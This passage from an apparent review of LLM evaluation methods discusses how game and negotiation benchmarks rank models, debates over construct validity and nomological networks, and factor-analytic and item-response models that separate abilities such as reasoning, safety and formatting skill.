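In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) found a similar link with general ability in a game where models haggle over one item. Models with higher scores on existing benchmarks tended to negotiate better, with exceptions. The six models also ranked in nearly the same order as sellers and as buyers, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. But GPT-4 Turbo won 8 percent of its games as the seller and 48 percent as the buyer, so a model's win rate can change a lot between roles even when the ranking barely changes.

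### What produces the order in GENSTRAT

A stable ranking of models across games shows that the games have something in common, but not what it is. Unreadable answers do not explain the ranking here. Models chose from a menu of legal moves and replied in JSON, and the program had to substitute a random move at most 0.33 percent of the time for any model. It made no substitutions in 25,945 moves by Llama, which came last by a wide margin.

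All the games, however, required models to read a long rulebook and answer in JSON, and either requirement could have weakened some models' play. Llama did worse in games with more possible situations, by 0.51 chips per standard deviation, but this fell to 0.20 once the researchers accounted for rulebook length, which ranged from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. Some of its apparent difficulty with complex games was therefore probably difficulty with long texts.

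There is little evidence that reasoning about the opponent produces the models' ranking. Another model rated 9,778 of the players' written explanations for planning, use of private information and reasoning about the opponent. More planning went with higher winnings in games where the best move depends heavily on later events, and more use of private information went with higher winnings in games where a player's own cards matter most. More reasoning about the opponent didn't go with higher winnings, even in games where the best move depends most on the opponent. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was also smaller in those games. More than half of the weakest models' deficit came from deals where they held weak cards, and the error that lost them the most was calling a bet with a poor hand.

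These ratings don't show that models can't reason about an opponent, because the standard test gave them little chance to learn how the opponent would play. Each match was a single deal, and the models kept no memory of earlier ones. When the researchers told models exactly how a programmed opponent would play, the models won about 0.7 chips more per game. Knowing what the other side will do also helped in TERMS-Bench.

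The same caution applies to the negotiation game, one of the six new games. The leaderboard predicted how much each model earned for itself (0.82) better than how much value the two sides created together (0.54). With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away. Avoiding such deals takes arithmetic and attention to one's own limit, so scores in a card game and a negotiation may agree partly because both depend on skills that have nothing to do with the other party.

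### Which measures ought to agree?

Correlations can support a claim about an ability only if researchers have said beforehand which ones they expect. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that they should do this by building a nomological network before building a benchmark, and defends this position against two rival accounts of validity.

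The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to have theory of mind rather than behave as if it did. Researchers studying models' inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviors, such as addition. A defender of Borsboom's causal account could reply that we should then stop attributing such abilities to models. Freiesleben considers this too strict, because talking about abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

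The inferential account, which Michael Kane later refined, builds on Messick's position that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. It suits the view that following the format is part of the skill. A company could have good grounds to use a negotiation score to choose a bargaining agent even if the score was weak evidence of theory of mind. Freiesleben, who applied Kane's approach to machine learning with Sebastian Zezulka in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), objects that it offers little help in working out what a complex ability like reasoning is. He adds that Kane, too, thought claims about such abilities typically need a nomological network.

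A nomological network defines an ability by its relations to tasks and to other abilities. Freiesleben bases an example network for reasoning on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Researchers would write tests for narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check whether this score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the check fails, either the tests or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

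Borsboom argues that correlations are not enough to show that a test is valid, "no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that any real causal structure would produce correlations, so a test that lacks them has a problem. But finding them is weak evidence that a test of language models is valid, because nearly all the models' scores rise together. Expecting zero correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence may also be unreasonable if larger models are better at both. For this reason, Kearns rejects applying whole theories of human ability to language models, noting that people have no equivalent of the scaling laws that predict a model's performance from its size.

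The dispute matters less for formatting than for reasoning. Researchers can measure the causal effect of format directly by changing it while keeping everything else the same, but they have no way to change only a model's understanding of other people.

### Looking for several abilities inside the scores

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain many test scores. In its basic form,

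$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a model's list of scores, $f$ is its level on each hidden ability, $L$ is how strongly each test depends on each ability, and $e$ is the part specific to each test. Kearns applied this to 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. One factor explained 72 percent of the variance that the tasks share. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar factor as a general ability of AI systems, but Kearns considers it the proxy for model size mentioned earlier.

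His structured capabilities model lets each ability depend on a language model's size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as size increases. It yielded three main factors, which explain 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, judgments about meaning such as detecting sarcasm, and keeping track of several steps.

Kearns says including size removed the dominant factor, but his own results suggest another cause. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced nearly the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent). Including size did improve the statistics that balance fit against complexity. When he used the abilities to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, his model had a smaller error than the main alternative on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce.

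The structured capabilities model can't isolate formatting with these data. All the tasks were multiple choice, and the program took whichever letter the language model gave the highest probability, so every answer was readable. With other data, the term $e$ could absorb a formatting quirk in one test. But if many tests required the same format, skill at that format would look like an ability that they all measure.

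Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute released in September 2026, analyzes single questions instead of whole tests. It uses multidimensional item response theory, a method from educational testing. With two abilities, the chance that a model gets a question right usually takes the form

$$P = \sigma(a_1 \theta_1 + a_2 \theta_2 - b)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's abilities, $a_1$ and $a_2$ show how much the question depends on each, $b$ is related to its difficulty and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

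Ai2 analyzed results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six labeled as reasoning and ten as safety. The analysis didn't use these labels, but it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning, and both appeared again each time the researchers repeated it. Some benchmarks didn't fit their labels. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, depended more on reasoning than on safety, so a low score may be partly due to a model misunderstanding the questions. Negotiation scores have the same kind of problem when they depend on arithmetic.

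Neither of the two dimensions is formatting, but this isn't evidence that formatting had no effect. The program finds patterns in the answers, and people then name them. If models that format badly lost points on all the reasoning benchmarks, some of their formatting trouble would end up in the dimension called general reasoning. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one of the safety benchmarks, states that this kind of analysis can show that one dimension is too few, but not what the others represent. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test takers than the exams these methods were designed for.

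Researchers could isolate formatting by including each question in two formats and adding a term for the required one:

$$P = \sigma(a\theta + c\phi J - b)$$

Here $\phi$ is a model's formatting skill, $J$ is 1 for the JSON version and 0 for the prose version, and $c$ is how much the format matters. This applies Campbell and Fiske's design to single questions. For the six-party game, having 100 models each play 20 games with tags and 20 in prose would take about 104,000 model calls, or about 24,000 if simple programs played the other five parties, as suggested earlier for the prompt ablations.
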